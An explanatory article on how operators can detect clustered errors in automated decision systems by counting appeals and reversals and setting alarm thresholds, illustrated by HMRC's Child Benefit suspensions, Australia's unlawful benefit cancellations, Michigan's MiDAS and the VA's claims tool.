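# Detecting clustered errors in automated decision systems: who counts reversals and how alarm thresholds are set in advance

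## Automated decisions, appeals and reversals

An automated decision system is software that makes a decision about a person, or prepares it so fully that staff mostly just confirm it. Public agencies use such systems to award and stop benefits, and banks and insurers use them to grant credit, settle claims and close accounts. The operator is the agency or company that uses the system to decide cases. An adverse decision refuses a person something, withdraws something from them or demands something of them. The person can usually file an appeal, which is any formal request for the operator or an outside body to review the decision. A reversal is an appeal outcome that sets aside or changes the decision in the person's favour.

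A reversal corrects one decision, but the software applies the same rules, data sources and model to every case. A single fault can therefore produce the same wrong decision many times, while each person affected sees only their own. Wrong decisions that share a cause are called clustered errors. A hundred people can win appeals before a dozen different reviewers without anyone noticing that they all won for the same reason. An organization therefore needs to decide who is responsible for noticing such patterns and how many reversals should raise an alarm.

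*Challenging the Machine* (Landau, Dempsey and colleagues, 2024), a report from a workshop of US officials, technologists, litigators and researchers, treats the ability to contest a decision as "a valuable way to discover systemic errors" as well as a matter of fairness. It recommends that agencies monitor the volume and nature of challenges to each deployed system, and treat a high rate as a possible sign of flaws that call for redesigning the system or even switching it off. The workshop summary also notes that hearings may be poorly suited to finding systemic errors in an AI tool, because their procedures exist to reach and review a single decision. Appeals still supply information about such errors, but someone outside the individual hearing has to pool it.

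### The path of one stopped payment

In August 2025 HM Revenue & Customs (HMRC), the UK tax authority, began a large check to find Child Benefit claimants who had moved abroad without telling it. HMRC pays the benefit to about 6.9 million families. *HMRC's use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026), an investigation by the National Audit Office, the UK's public spending watchdog, sets out the process step by step. *Calls for inquiry as faulty Home Office data leaves thousands*, an article on the Northern Irish news site The Detail, describes one affected family. Sharna Vincent and her family had booked a trip to Portugal for October 2023 but cancelled it because of a serious illness.

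The process started with the Home Office, the interior ministry, comparing its travel data with HMRC's list of claimants and telling HMRC which of them appeared to have been out of the country for 12 weeks or more. Airlines send passenger details to the Home Office before a flight, so the data can include people who booked but stayed at home. At this point the Home Office holds the passenger record, HMRC holds the match, and the claimant knows of neither. A pilot the year before had covered the previous 12 months of travel. The full rollout covered five years, a change that HMRC had not planned and discovered only after the rollout began. By late 2025, a trip booked for 2023 would have fallen outside the pilot's 12-month period.

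HMRC then ran fixed checks, such as whether claimants had died or were serving the Crown abroad, which removed 2,077 of 40,537 matches. In the pilot, experienced staff had also searched payroll tax (PAYE) records for signs that claimants still had a job in the UK. HMRC moved that check to the end of the process because it had only temporary staff available and thought the work too complicated for them.

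HMRC then sent the notice and stopped the payment at the same time. Vincent received her letter on 15 October 2025. Claimants had a month to send proof of residence: return tickets, a letter from the child's school, bank statements and a summary from their doctor. For trips to countries in the European Economic Area, the form had 73 questions over 14 pages. Claimants and HMRC both hold a record of this step, but HMRC could not tell the National Audit Office how many people had received the long form because it could not easily extract the data. Without such a count, the records are of little use for finding a pattern.

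HMRC logged more than 22,500 calls from claimants by February 2026. It could track complaints only for its Child Benefit compliance work as a whole, and the overall number of Child Benefit complaints did not rise. Staff read any evidence they received and either restored the payment or ended it by letter. They also ended it if the claimant did not reply. A claimant who disagreed could ask for a "mandatory reconsideration", which is HMRC's own review, and then appeal to a tribunal. HMRC holds the review file.

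The tribunal's decision notice differs from the other records because an outsider wrote it. JUSTICE's *Reforming Benefits Decision-Making* (2021), a report by a British law reform charity, calls for better use of the feedback in these notices. The Department for Work and Pensions (DWP), which runs most other British benefits, collated the main reasons claimants won, but only for one disability benefit. JUSTICE suggested that the courts service supply the notices in a searchable format. When a tribunal finds for the claimant, the operator restores the payment. By then, the evidence of that one mistake is spread across the Home Office, HMRC, the courts service and the family.

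HMRC maintains that it did not use automated decision-making, because its staff made each decision to suspend. The EDPS's *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), a paper from the EU's data protection supervisor, treats a process as in effect automated if a person accepts an output mainly because a system produced it. Landau and colleagues make the same point with a loan officer who must refuse everyone at or below a set credit score. By this test the suspensions were fairly clearly automated, since fixed checks removed 5 per cent of the matches and HMRC was working through the rest. The later decisions to end a payment are less clear, because staff interpreted documents to make them.

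### Appeal, complaint, override, correction

An appeal is a request for a different decision. A complaint is an expression of dissatisfaction, for example about a rude letter or a long wait on the telephone, and it can succeed while the decision stands. In a staff override, an employee rejects the system's output before it takes effect, so the person concerned may never hear of it. Staff seldom do this. According to the EDPS, they may fear the consequences if the system turns out to have been right, or feel unqualified to challenge it. A low number of overrides is therefore weak evidence that a system works well. An operator can also make a correction without being asked, when it finds the mistake itself.

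The Child Benefit case shows how much depends on which of these is counted. Once the problem was clear, HMRC ran a simplified payroll check on the suspended claims and automatically restored 5,327 payments, which were corrections. Thousands of other claimants got their money back by answering the letter or, later, by confirming their eligibility over the telephone. They were replying to an enquiry, not appealing. Marks (2026), HMRC's chief executive, told Parliament's Treasury Committee that by late July 2026 HMRC had confirmed about 14,400 of some 23,800 claimants as eligible. There had been only about 300 mandatory reconsiderations by the end of April. Anyone tracking only formal appeals would have seen few cases, and only months after the payments were suspended.

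Even the operator's own totals are hard to reconcile. Tomlinson (2026), in *Child Benefit*, a Treasury minister's written answer to Parliament, concedes that HMRC could not fully separate the claims it had confirmed through payroll data from those where the claimant had sent evidence. In the same month, HMRC said it had reinstated about 17,000 cases (Civil Service World, *HMRC reinstates 17,000 frozen Child Benefit cases after checks error*). The later table from Marks shows 13,100 claimants confirmed eligible by that January. The totals may differ because some payments were restored before the claims were confirmed, but in that case they measure different things, and neither is a count of reversals.

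### Four counts and two rates

Everything else depends on four counts: decisions, adverse decisions, appeals and reversals. Suppose an insurer's system decides 10,000 claims in a year and refuses 2,000 of them. One hundred customers appeal, and the insurer or an ombudsman decides all the appeals and reverses 40 of the refusals.

The reversal rate is reversals divided by appeals decided, here 40 out of 100, or 40 per cent. The error rate is wrong decisions divided by all decisions, whether or not anyone appealed, and it cannot be calculated from these four counts. If all 40 reversals corrected real mistakes and the system made no others, the error rate is 0.4 per cent. If 40 per cent of all 2,000 refusals were wrong, the 800 wrong refusals alone put the error rate at 8 per cent, and any wrongly paid claims would raise it. People who appeal are not a random sample of those refused, so the reversal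 rate alone is not enough to determine which case is true. An insurer that quotes "40 reversals in 10,000 decisions" as its accuracy and a journalist who writes that the system is wrong 40 per cent of the time both wrongly infer the error rate from reversals alone, which can make it look too low in the insurer's figure and too high in the journalist's.

An error rate also depends on what counts as a wrong decision, and the operator and its critics may disagree about that. In the Child Benefit check, HMRC eventually looked at nearly every suspended claim and found that about 60 per cent of the claimants were eligible. HMRC says the law lets it suspend a payment where there appears to be a question over eligibility, even if the claimant later proves to be entitled. The National Audit Office concluded that HMRC had suspended more eligible claimants than it needed to.

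### What a reversal can mean

A reversal may mean that the first decision was wrong given the information the operator had. It may also mean that the claimant brought new evidence, in which case the first decision could have been reasonable at the time, or that the reviewer was more lenient.

British tribunals' decisions on Personal Independence Payment (PIP), the disability benefit for which DWP does collate the reasons for reversals, show how hard those reasons are to separate. *Only on in a hundred PIP appeals won on new claimant evidence*, an article on the advice site Benefits and Work, takes its figures for 2021 to September 2023 from a minister's answer to Parliament. New written evidence was the main reason for 1 per cent of the overturned decisions, and persuasive oral evidence for 34 per cent. In 58 per cent, the tribunal reached a different conclusion on substantially the same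 facts, and the remaining 7 per cent had other reasons. Disability Rights UK's *7 in 10 PIP appeals won on the same evidence* cites nearly identical figures for 2021 to dispute DWP's claim that it loses mainly because claimants produce new evidence at the hearing.

The figures do refute that claim as far as documents are concerned, but they do not establish that DWP was wrong in all the other cases. A claimant may tell a tribunal something DWP never knew, or something it would have learned by asking. Two careful people can also disagree about the same disability file. *Personal Independence Payment*, Parallel Parliament's copy of a ministerial answer on the same subject, warns that the figures come from a complex match across data sets and need caution. Someone also has to choose which reason to record for each successful appeal. DWP's *Freedom of Information request 3183/2013* (2013) mentions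 a drop-down list of primary reasons, and quotes a 2012 pilot in which oral evidence accounted for 40.5 per cent of successful appeals and a different view of the same facts for 15.1 per cent. The pilot predates PIP, so comparing its figures with those for PIP does not show a trend. Still, a change in how people use such a list would look the same in the data as a change in why decisions fail.

Reversal rates can also change because the review has changed. JUSTICE found that the success rate for PIP claimants at DWP's own review stage stayed around 20 per cent until mid-2018 and then gradually increased. In 2019 DWP began contacting claimants during the review to collect further evidence, which could raise the reversal rate even if first decisions were as good as before. A more lenient review could also raise it. The National Audit Office thought it likely that HMRC's telephone confirmations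 had lowered the standard of proof, so the 14,400 eligible claimants may include some who would have failed a stricter check.

### Baselines, thresholds and two ways to be wrong

Some reversals and complaints occur even when a system works as intended, so a count of them is useful only when compared with an expected level, or baseline. At a school, for example, the baseline might be the three or four pupils who go to the nurse with stomach ache in an ordinary week, whatever the cook does. The nurse and the cook agree on an alarm threshold of ten pupils in one week, at which the kitchen will throw out its stock and trace the supplier.

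Suppose a school kitchen throws away its food once ten pupils have gone to the nurse. If a winter virus sends eleven pupils to the nurse, the kitchen throws away good food, which is a false alarm. If bad chicken makes thirty pupils ill but only six see the nurse because most fall ill at home, the kitchen keeps serving it, which is a missed failure. It is also a missed failure if the tenth pupil comes on Friday afternoon, after the kitchen has served the chicken all week. A threshold of five would catch the bad chicken, but the kitchen would throw away good food more often.

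HMRC had a baseline problem of this sort. It expected more calls as it opened more enquiries, so a rise in calls did not by itself indicate a fault, and it saw the need to act only around mid-October. The National Audit Office calculated a more informative measure, weekly calls per active enquiry. This rose from 4 per cent in the week of 15 September to 13 per cent in the week of 29 September and 19 per cent in early November. A threshold of 11 per cent would have raised an alarm at the start of October, before more than 14,000 of the suspensions, but that threshold is easy to choose after seeing the figures. A threshold of 9 per cent would have raised one in the week of 11 August, on 85 calls from 871 active enquiries. HMRC had already dropped the upfront payroll check by then, so that alarm would have been correct, though based on thin evidence.

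## When errors form a cluster

Errors form a cluster when they share a cause. A rise in calls or reversals suggests that something may be wrong, but it does not show whether the cases are related. Clustered errors often bunch together in one office, one month or one type of case. People tend to notice this bunching, but it is only evidence of a shared cause. A more direct test is whether a single correction, such as changing a line of code or replacing a data file, would have prevented all of the errors. If each wrong decision needs its own correction, the errors are scattered.

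Suppose a housing benefit office makes 10,000 decisions in a year and gets 200 of them wrong. The 200 errors might be unrelated slips, such as a misread payslip or a letter scanned into the wrong file, or an outdated table of local rents might have caused them all. The error rate is 2 per cent either way. But if the rent table is the cause, the office can stop the errors in an afternoon and find everyone affected by searching for the cases that used it, whereas correcting one unrelated slip does nothing for the other 199.

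A high overall error rate is therefore a different problem from a cluster. If careful assessors often disagree about disability claims, many decisions may be wrong without sharing a fault. A cluster can also be very small compared with the number of people in a programme, as the Australian case below shows.

Unequal treatment, in which one group fares worse than another, is distinct from clustering. It can result from a cluster of errors, such as when software rejects surnames with apostrophes, or from hundreds of separate judgements by biased staff. A cluster can also affect every group alike.

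A gradual decline in accuracy is the hardest of these to separate from a cluster. If an insurer's software estimates repair costs from 2022 prices, its estimates get a little worse each year. The errors share a cause, and updating the prices would fix them, so they meet the test for a cluster. But they have no clear starting date, and an alarm designed to catch a sudden jump may miss them for a long time.

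### Two definitions of a systemic issue

Australian law has a related term, "systemic issues". The Act governing the Administrative Review Tribunal, which reviews decisions by federal agencies, requires the tribunal's President to inform ministers and agencies of systemic issues in its cases, but does not define the term. The memorandum explaining the bill uses it 33 times, also without a definition, and comes closest with the phrase "patterns of error or other systemic defects". In a July conference paper, Kyrou (2026), the tribunal's President, wrote that a systemic issue must be common to a number of decisions, adversely affect the people concerned, and arise from an agency's repeated application of a policy, practice, procedure or interpretation of the law.

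The third condition is close to the idea of a shared cause. But none of the three conditions requires the decisions to be wrong, so some systemic issues are not clustered errors. An agency can cause hardship by repeatedly applying a lawful policy, and one of Kyrou's two formal notices so far arose from an agency's reading of the law that the High Court later upheld.

The Australian Financial Complaints Authority, which settles disputes between financial firms and their customers, has a looser definition. It treats an issue as systemic if it is likely to affect other consumers or small businesses besides the person who complained. Its common indicators include repeated complaints and sudden increases, but it also tells firms to consider whether a single complaint points to a systemic issue. One of its examples is a life insurance document with contradictory terms about premium increases, which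 is likely to affect everyone who holds the same policy.

Kyrou's conditions refer to what an agency has done repeatedly, while AFCA's definition requires only a likely effect on others. The difference matters most for a one-off fault. If a corrupted file causes a bank to charge 500 customers the wrong interest one night, it is debatable whether the bank has "repeatedly applied" a practice. The case easily fits AFCA's definition, because AFCA lists system malfunctions among the causes of systemic issues. Under AFCA's approach, the alarm threshold should therefore sometimes be a single complaint. Counting complaints is useful when the cause is unknown, but if the first complaint identifies a fault in a rule that applies to everyone, there is no reason to wait for more.

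### A wrong rule

Australia's Targeted Compliance Framework penalises unemployed people who don't meet the conditions of their benefits, such as attending appointments or applying for jobs. The Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (DEWR) is responsible for the policy, and Services Australia pays the benefits and applies the penalties. After repeated failures, a person enters a "penalty zone". If they fail a third time there, their payments are cancelled, and they lose four weeks of payments and have to apply again.

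*Automation in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025), an investigation by the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who handles complaints about federal agencies, explains how these cancellations became unlawful. A Services Australia employee decided whether the person had a reasonable excuse for the third failure. If the employee recorded that there was none, the software cancelled the payment automatically. This was lawful until 8 April 2022, because the law said the payment "must" be cancelled. An amendment then changed "must" to "may", so someone had to consider whether cancellation was appropriate. It might not be, for example, if the person had missed a morning appointment but turned up later that day. Nobody changed the software, and the staff did not consider the question either.

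DEWR believed the amendment would only give existing practice a firmer legal basis. Its policy team thought its lawyers understood how the automation worked, and the lawyers thought the policy team understood what the new wording meant. In April 2021, when the amendment was still a draft, Services Australia asked for more detail about the removal of "must" and called it "critically important" to meet. DEWR replied after the meeting that it did not expect any changes to processes, and the Ombudsman found no sign that Services Australia raised the matter again.

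Both agencies ran quality checks, but these could not detect the fault. DEWR tested whether its software followed the department's business rules, and the Ombudsman could not establish that anyone had tested those rules against the law. Services Australia checked whether decisions had support in legislation, but it assumed that the automatic cancellations were lawful. DEWR's staff found several other faults in the same software. One kept people in the penalty zone too long, and the repair introduced a new fault that led to 99 incorrect penalties for 73 people. In those cases the software was not doing what DEWR intended, whereas the cancellations worked as DEWR intended but no longer complied with the law.

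Outside lawyers noticed the problem in September 2023 while advising DEWR on something else. DEWR received draft legal advice in March 2024 and paused the cancellations on 4 July 2024, almost ten months after the first warning. The Ombudsman counted 964 people whose payments the system had unlawfully cancelled. Another 45 received automatic cancellations under a related provision after the pause. IDM's *Automated Decisions Breached Law for Thousands*, a trade news article, put the number at 9,642, probably because a footnote mark "2" directly follows "964" in the Ombudsman's text. The true figure is tiny compared with the scheme's caseload of about 700,000 people in May 2025, so monitoring only the overall error rate would probably never have revealed the problem.

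The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Fairness in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025), a second report published that December, puts the number of unlawful decisions at 985, affecting the same 964 people. Some of them might still have lost their payments under a lawful process, because an employee considering their cases might also have decided to cancel. DEWR had recommended compensation for 651 people by the start of December, but the Ombudsman considered its approach to compensation unfair, so that figure is a poor guide to how many decisions would have been different.

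The second report also shows why a cluster and unequal treatment need separate explanations. First Nations people made up 46 per cent of those with unlawful cancellations, but on average only 16 per cent of the people using the main employment service. The legal fault applied to every cancellation under the provision, so the disparity must have arisen earlier, in who reached a third penalty. Correcting the software would make the cancellations lawful but would not necessarily change the disparity. DEWR expects to resume the cancellations that remain paused, including those under this provision, in early 2027.

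### A faulty data source

In HMRC's Child Benefit check, the main problem was the data. Besides cancelled trips, the National Audit Office lists several reasons why travel records could wrongly suggest that a family was living abroad. The matching used only flights, so people who flew out and returned by ferry or through the Channel Tunnel could appear not to have come back. So could people in Northern Ireland who flew out and returned through the Republic of Ireland and over the land border. Some travel records were incorrect or belonged to someone else. In some cases the child had been born after the supposed absence.

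The latest figures from Marks, taken from a nearly finished check, show that about 14,400 claimants were eligible out of 23,700 closed cases (61 per cent). By December 2025, HMRC had found the claimant ineligible in only 8 per cent of closed cases, but by February the share was 41 per cent. The system had not changed in those two months. HMRC had finished most of the eligible cases first and closed most of the ineligible ones in January and February. Any error rate based on the cases closed so far can therefore be badly misleading.

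The errors clustered geographically. In Northern Ireland, 744 of the 826 claimants (90 per cent) were eligible. Subtracting these from the totals leaves about 13,700 eligible claimants out of 22,900 elsewhere, or 60 per cent. At that rate, Northern Ireland would have had about 490 eligible claimants, and chance would rarely move that number by more than about 30. The excess of 250 almost certainly has a cause other than chance, and the land border is the obvious one. Marks confirms that the figures include people who left the UK for the Republic of Ireland, and HMRC now excludes this group.

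This is evidence of clustering by place of residence, which only approximates travel route. Marks gives no separate figures for people who came home by ferry or train, so it is unclear how strongly their cases clustered. Northern Ireland also accounts for only about 5 per cent of all eligible claimants, so someone who investigated only the most visible cluster would have found a real fault but left the other 95 per cent unexplained.

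Whether this was one cluster or several is also debatable. Each fault had its own correction, and HMRC made several of these corrections for its second rollout in March 2026. It added ferry and rail data, removed Northern Ireland claimants who had travelled to Ireland, and screened out cases where the child was born after the absence. But the faults all involved HMRC treating an incomplete travel record as sufficient reason to stop a payment. Both descriptions are accurate, but treating the faults as separate clusters is more useful for repairing the matching, while treating them as one is more useful for deciding whether to suspend anyone's payments before asking them for evidence.

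The missing payroll check explains part of the problem but probably not most of it. The simplified version that HMRC ran later cleared only a little over a third of the eligible claimants. It could not help people who were self-employed, for example. Even in the pilot, where experienced staff did the check first, HMRC found that only 61 per cent of the claimants it investigated were ineligible. It regarded this as a good result, because the figure for its other Child Benefit enquiries was 50 per cent. HMRC therefore did not see a large number of eligible claimants among those suspended as a sign of a fault.

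### A faulty decision path

Software may settle some cases alone and send others to a member of staff, and a fault may affect only one of these groups. Michigan's unemployment agency used a system called MiDAS, which identified suspected benefit fraud and imposed penalties between October 2013 and August 2015. The agency later reviewed 62,784 of the findings that nobody had appealed. Its parent department, the Michigan Talent Investment Agency, announced the final results in *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017).

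| Path | Findings reviewed | Share the agency overturned |
|---|---|---|
| Computer alone | 40,195 | 85% |
| Computer, then an investigator | 22,589 | 44% |

The operator made all of these corrections. Appeals had dealt with another 4,955 cases, only about 7 per cent of the fraud findings from the period.

The University of Michigan's Ford School (2024) instead gives the system's error rate as 93 per cent. That figure comes from an earlier stage of the review, which Michigan Public's *State review* (2016) described as covering only some of the cases. Michigan Building Trades' *Enhanced state reviews take second look at 'false' unemployment claims* (2017) reports that the agency had reviewed 22,427 cases and found no fraud in 20,965 of them. The 85 per cent figure is better for the fully automated path because it covers far more cases.

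According to the Talent Investment Agency, people in most of the overturned fraud cases had received benefits they were not entitled to but had not intended to commit fraud. This suggests that the same fault in the process led from an overpayment to a finding of fraud in many of these cases.

The error rate in the table is about half as high for cases that reached an investigator, but the investigator's involvement may not be the cause. The agency did not assign cases to the two paths at random, so the cases that reached an investigator may have been different to begin with. Staff involvement also did not prevent clustered errors. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *UIA reviewing remaining cases of potential fraud identified by computer* (2017) describes the investigator cases as ones that the computer had flagged and that later involved agency staff and contact with the claimant.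 By May 2017 the agency had reviewed 14,454 of them and overturned 6,872. A single practice accounted for 72 per cent of the overturned findings, according to the agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017).

The agency averaged a person's wages over a whole quarter. Suppose a cook earns $6,500 in the first five weeks of a quarter, loses her job, and correctly claims benefits for the other eight weeks. Spread over 13 weeks, her wages come to $500 a week, so she appears to have worked and hidden her earnings during all eight weeks of her claim. The US Department of Labor later disallowed this use of averages. Averaging produced roughly 4,900 of the overturned findings in the staff path, compared with about 1,000 where the agency had obtained new information from the claimant. An investigator who works from the same averaged wages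 as the computer is likely to make the same mistake.

### A fault that affects everyone

A reviewer in Michigan could compare the two paths. If the computer had decided every case alone, there would have been no second group with a lower rate. A fault that affects everyone equally is the first hard case for the definition, because no group stands out and it may seem odd to speak of a cluster.

Suppose a benefits agency has 50 offices, each with about 10 reversals in a normal month. A software update then introduces a wrong rule everywhere, and reversals rise to about 20 per office. Comparing the offices with one another will show nothing unusual, because each is close to the average. The errors are still a cluster, with the whole caseload as the group, because they share a cause and one correction would end them. They would also count as systemic under Kyrou's conditions and AFCA's definition,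 neither of which requires one group to do worse than another.

The agency can find such a fault by comparing this month with earlier months if the errors began on a particular date and it kept the earlier counts. If the rule was wrong from the day the system started, there are no sound earlier months to use. The Australian cancellations were even harder to detect because they became unlawful when the law changed on a known date, but the software did not change, so the number of cancellations gave no reason for suspicion. In a case like that, someone has to compare the decisions with an outside standard, by checking the rule against the statute or by reviewing a random sample of decisions from scratch.

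### A bunch that arises by chance

The opposite hard case is a bunch with no common cause. Take the same 50 offices, and suppose that nothing is wrong with any of them. Each expects 10 reversals a month, and each reversal is independent of the others. The monthly counts will then vary around 10 according to the Poisson distribution, a standard model for counts of independent events. It gives the chance *p* that one particular office reaches a certain count. The chance that at least one of the 50 offices reaches it is

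$$1-(1-p)^{50}.$$

If each of 50 offices has a 1.4 per cent chance of 18 or more reversals in a month, the chance that all 50 stay below 18 is 0.986 to the power of 50, or about 49 per cent. At least one office therefore reaches 18 in about 51 per cent of months.

| Reversals in one month | Chance for one particular office | Chance for at least one of 50 offices |
|---|---|---|
| 16 or more | 4.9% | 92% |
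| 18 or more | 1.4% | 51% |
| 20 or more | 0.35% | 16% |
| 25 or more | 0.005% | 0.2% |

A manager who checks a single office and finds 20 reversals in a month, twice the usual number, has good reason to be surprised. But the highest count among all 50 offices will reach 20 fairly often. Even if every office is working as it should, the chance that at least one will have a month with 20 or more reversals during a year is about 87 per cent. A count of 25 or more would be much more surprising, because chance would produce one somewhere among the 50 offices only about once in 35 years.

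A chance bunch is not a cluster, because no correction would have prevented it. However, 20 reversals caused by bad luck look the same in a monthly table as 20 caused by a faulty rule. Statistical tests can allow for the number of offices searched, but they give only a probability. The manager can learn more by reading the 20 files. There is probably a fault if 14 of them involve the same rent table, and probably not if they involve 20 different things. Waiting a month also helps, since an office with no fault has only about a 1 in 290 chance of reaching 20 in the following month, but any real fault will continue during that month.

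The calculation assumes that reversals are independent, but often they are not. If a local advice centre helps a dozen people to appeal in the same month, their successful appeals will arrive together because of the centre's help, even if the original mistakes were unrelated.

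## What a reversal rate shows about the error rate

Because a reversal rate depends partly on who appeals, the worse of two systems can have the lower one.

The relationship is easiest to see in a batch of refusals, since people rarely appeal against a decision in their favour. Let *e* be the share of refusals that are wrong. A wrongly refused person appeals with probability *a*<sub>w</sub> and, having appealed, wins with probability *w*<sub>w</sub>. For a rightly refused person, the same two probabilities are *a*<sub>r</sub> and *w*<sub>r</sub>. As a share of all refusals, appeals by wrongly refused people are then *e* times *a*<sub>w</sub>, and their reversals are that product times *w*<sub>w</sub>. Doing the same for rightly refused people, who make up the remaining 1 − *e*, and dividing all reversals by all appeals gives the reversal rate *R*:

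$$R=\frac{e\,a_w w_w+(1-e)\,a_r w_r}{e\,a_w+(1-e)\,a_r}$$

The operator knows *R* and the share of refusals that are appealed, which is the denominator of the fraction. These two values are not enough to determine the five unknown quantities on the right side of the equation.

Suppose for now that reviewers are perfect, so anyone who appeals wins if they were wrongly refused and loses if they were rightly refused. System A's refusal letters list the income and savings figures behind each decision, so people can check them. System B's letters state only that the person is not eligible.

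| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Refusals | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Wrong refusals | 500 (5%) | 2,000 (20%) |
| Appeals by wrongly refused people | 200 (40% of them) | 80 (4% of them) |
| Appeals by rightly refused people | 95 (1% of them) | 160 (2% of them) |
| All appeals | 295 | 240 |
| Reversals | 200 | 80 |
| Reversal rate | 68% | 33% |
| Wrong refusals that remain | 300 | 1,920 |

System B makes four times as many mistakes as System A, but its reversal rate is half as high. Other simple measures also make B look better. It has fewer appeals, and its reversals are 0.8 per cent of its refusals, compared with 2 per cent for A. A minister with only these figures would send the inspectors to A, even though it makes fewer mistakes.

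With perfect reviewers, the formula becomes simpler if both rates are written as odds, meaning the chance that something is so divided by the chance that it is not:

$$\frac{R}{1-R}=\frac{e}{1-e}\times\frac{a_w}{a_r}$$

The last fraction is how many times more likely a wrongly refused person is to appeal than a rightly refused one. It is 40 in system A and 2 in system B, which more than cancels out the difference in error rates. Without some knowledge of that fraction, we can infer very little from the counts. B's 80 reversals in 240 appeals prove only that at least 80 refusals were wrong and at least 160 were right, so the error rate among its refusals could be anywhere from 0.8 to 98.4 per cent.

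Real reviewers make mistakes too. If they reverse only 80 per cent of the wrong refusals that reach them, and also 10 per cent of the right ones, A's reversal rate drops to 57 per cent. B's stays at 33 per cent, because the 16 refusals they wrongly reverse happen to offset the 16 they wrongly uphold. With these reviewers, even a system that never wrongly refused anyone would have a baseline reversal rate of 10 per cent.

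### When a change in the rate is informative

Comparing a system with its own past avoids much of this difficulty. The operator does not need to know how much more likely wrongly refused people are to appeal than rightly refused people, as long as that ratio stays the same. If it does, and reviewers are close to perfect, a doubling of the reversal odds means the odds of a wrong refusal have also doubled.

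Here are three things that could happen to system B, again with perfect reviewers:

| Change | Wrong refusals | Appeals | Reversals | Reversal rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 240 | 80 | 33% |
| More refusals are wrong | 30% | 260 | 120 | 46% |
| Everyone becomes twice as likely to appeal | 20% | 480 | 160 | 33% |
| Only wrongly refused people become twice as likely to appeal | 20% | 320 | 160 | 50% |

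A free online appeal form might make everyone twice as likely to appeal. Appeals and reversals would both double, but the reversal rate would stay the same. A general rise in appeals therefore distorts the reversal rate less than a raw count of reversals. The rate can still mislead if the operator starts sending better letters, like system A's. More people with a good case would then recognise it, and the reversal rate would rise even if the error rate had not changed.

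A change in the reversal rate is most informative when it is sudden and the operator knows what else changed at the time. A software update can alter thousands of decisions overnight, whereas people's willingness to appeal usually changes more slowly, unless the law, the decision letters or the supply of free advice changes. It also helps to compare the results with cases that the software does not handle. If an insurer updates its software for water damage claims, and reversals rise for water damage but not for theft, a new appeal form used by all customers is unlikely to explain the rise.

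The insurer should group these appeals by the date of the original refusal. Otherwise a decision made before the update but reversed months later will count against the new version.

### Veterans' claims sent back for more evidence

The US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) is in a dispute over such a change. The VA pays disability compensation to veterans, and in December 2021 it introduced a tool called Automated Decision Support. The Beam, a newsroom at Arizona State University, investigated the tool, and KSL, a Utah news site, published the investigation.

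For certain medical conditions, the tool collects a veteran's records, scans them for keywords and writes a summary. It then decides whether the claim is ready for an employee, called a rater, or the veteran needs another medical examination first. The rater uses the summary as a reference when setting the compensation. The law requires the VA to help veterans obtain evidence, so sending a claim to the rater without a necessary examination is a "duty-to-assist" error. The VA used the tool for nearly 300,000 decisions in 2023 and was using it for about 50,000 a month by April 2026.

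A veteran who disagrees with a decision can ask for a higher-level review. Reviewers can send the decision back so that staff collect more evidence and reconsider it. They sent back about 23 per cent of the decisions they reviewed in fiscal year 2021, just before the tool's launch, and 35 per cent in fiscal 2026. The number of evidence errors the VA recorded rose from about 66,000 to 329,000 a year.

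The VA denies that the tool causes errors. Its press secretary attributes the increase to a fourfold rise in the number of denials that went to higher-level review between 2020 and 2026. Margarita Devlin, a senior VA official, told Congress in April 2026 that accuracy was improving. She cited a score of nearly 94 per cent over 12 months, the highest in two years, though below the VA's target of 96 per cent.

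The fourfold rise in appeals is a reasonable explanation for most of the extra recorded errors. The VA records these errors only when a veteran appeals, so four times as many appeals would have turned 66,000 errors into about 264,000 if nothing else had changed. The rise does not explain why reviewers sent back a larger share of appealed decisions. As in the example of the online appeal form, more appeals don't change the rate unless the mix of people appealing changes. The Beam raised this with the press secretary, who did not address it.

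The share sent back covers only decisions that veterans disputed. It is also not quite a reversal rate, because the VA may deny a claim again after collecting the missing evidence. The 94 per cent score comes from a sample that includes approvals as well as denials, so it could hold steady while denials got worse if approvals improved. The VA also scores each medical condition separately. If mistakes are independent, a score of 94 per cent per condition means that only 73 per cent of claims covering five conditions are right on every condition.

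The two figures are compatible. As a rough illustration, if the VA's 6 per cent of mistakes is the error rate and the 35 per cent is a reversal rate with perfect reviewers, then by the odds formula veterans with a wrong decision are about 8.4 times as likely to appeal as the others. The published percentages fit two accounts of what has changed since 2021. If the ratio was the same in 2021, the 23 per cent sent back then implies an error rate of about 3.4 per cent, so the error rate has nearly doubled. If the error rate was already 6 per cent in 2021, the ratio must have risen from 4.7 to 8.4, which could happen if more veterans had lawyers who knew which denials were worth disputing.

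Neither account isolates the effect of the tool. The VA's statistics do not separate automated mistakes from human ones, and the share sent back covers all conditions, including those for which the VA does not use the tool. The evidence that the tool makes mistakes is stronger than the evidence that it has increased their number. Employees in three regional offices told the American Legion, a veterans' organisation, that it often misses details. In a 2025 case, an appeals judge found "significant discrepancies" between an automated summary and a veteran's actual treatment records. But employees who read long medical files by hand also miss things, and none of these accounts compares their work with the tool's.

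The VA could settle much of this with data it probably has. It extended the tool to more conditions and regional offices over several years. If the tool causes errors, the share sent back should rise for each condition soon after the tool arrives and stay flat for conditions still waiting for it. A change in who appeals would more likely affect both groups. This comparison will soon become harder, because the VA plans to apply the tool to 90 per cent of claims by the end of 2027. The VA could also have reviewers check a random sample of denials that nobody appealed, without knowing whether the tool had prepared the file.

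### Who appeals

The formula treats all wrongly refused people alike, but some find it much easier to appeal than others. In Psyche's *When a machine does you wrong, what should you do*, Aziz Huq, a law professor at the University of Chicago, gives the example of students whose exam results come from a statistical prediction. Families with more money and knowledge are more likely to appeal, so a right of individual appeal will probably correct more of their children's grades. If the prediction already favoured wealthy schools, appeals would make the bias worse, because wealthy students would have their low grades raised and nobody would appeal against the grades that were too high.

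Huq adds that appeals could increase the total number of errors. If most appeals come from parents of students who deserved their low grades, and reviewers sometimes give in, the reviewers will replace correct grades with wrong ones. He concludes that people need a right to a well-calibrated system more than a right to dispute their own result, and that mandatory audits or an ombudsman would enforce that right better than individual lawsuits.

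The essay gives reasons to expect this pattern but no data on which families appeal, and the size of the effect surely varies. A benefits agency whose claimants are all poor may have a smaller gap than an exam board, or its gap may be between people with and without an advice centre nearby.

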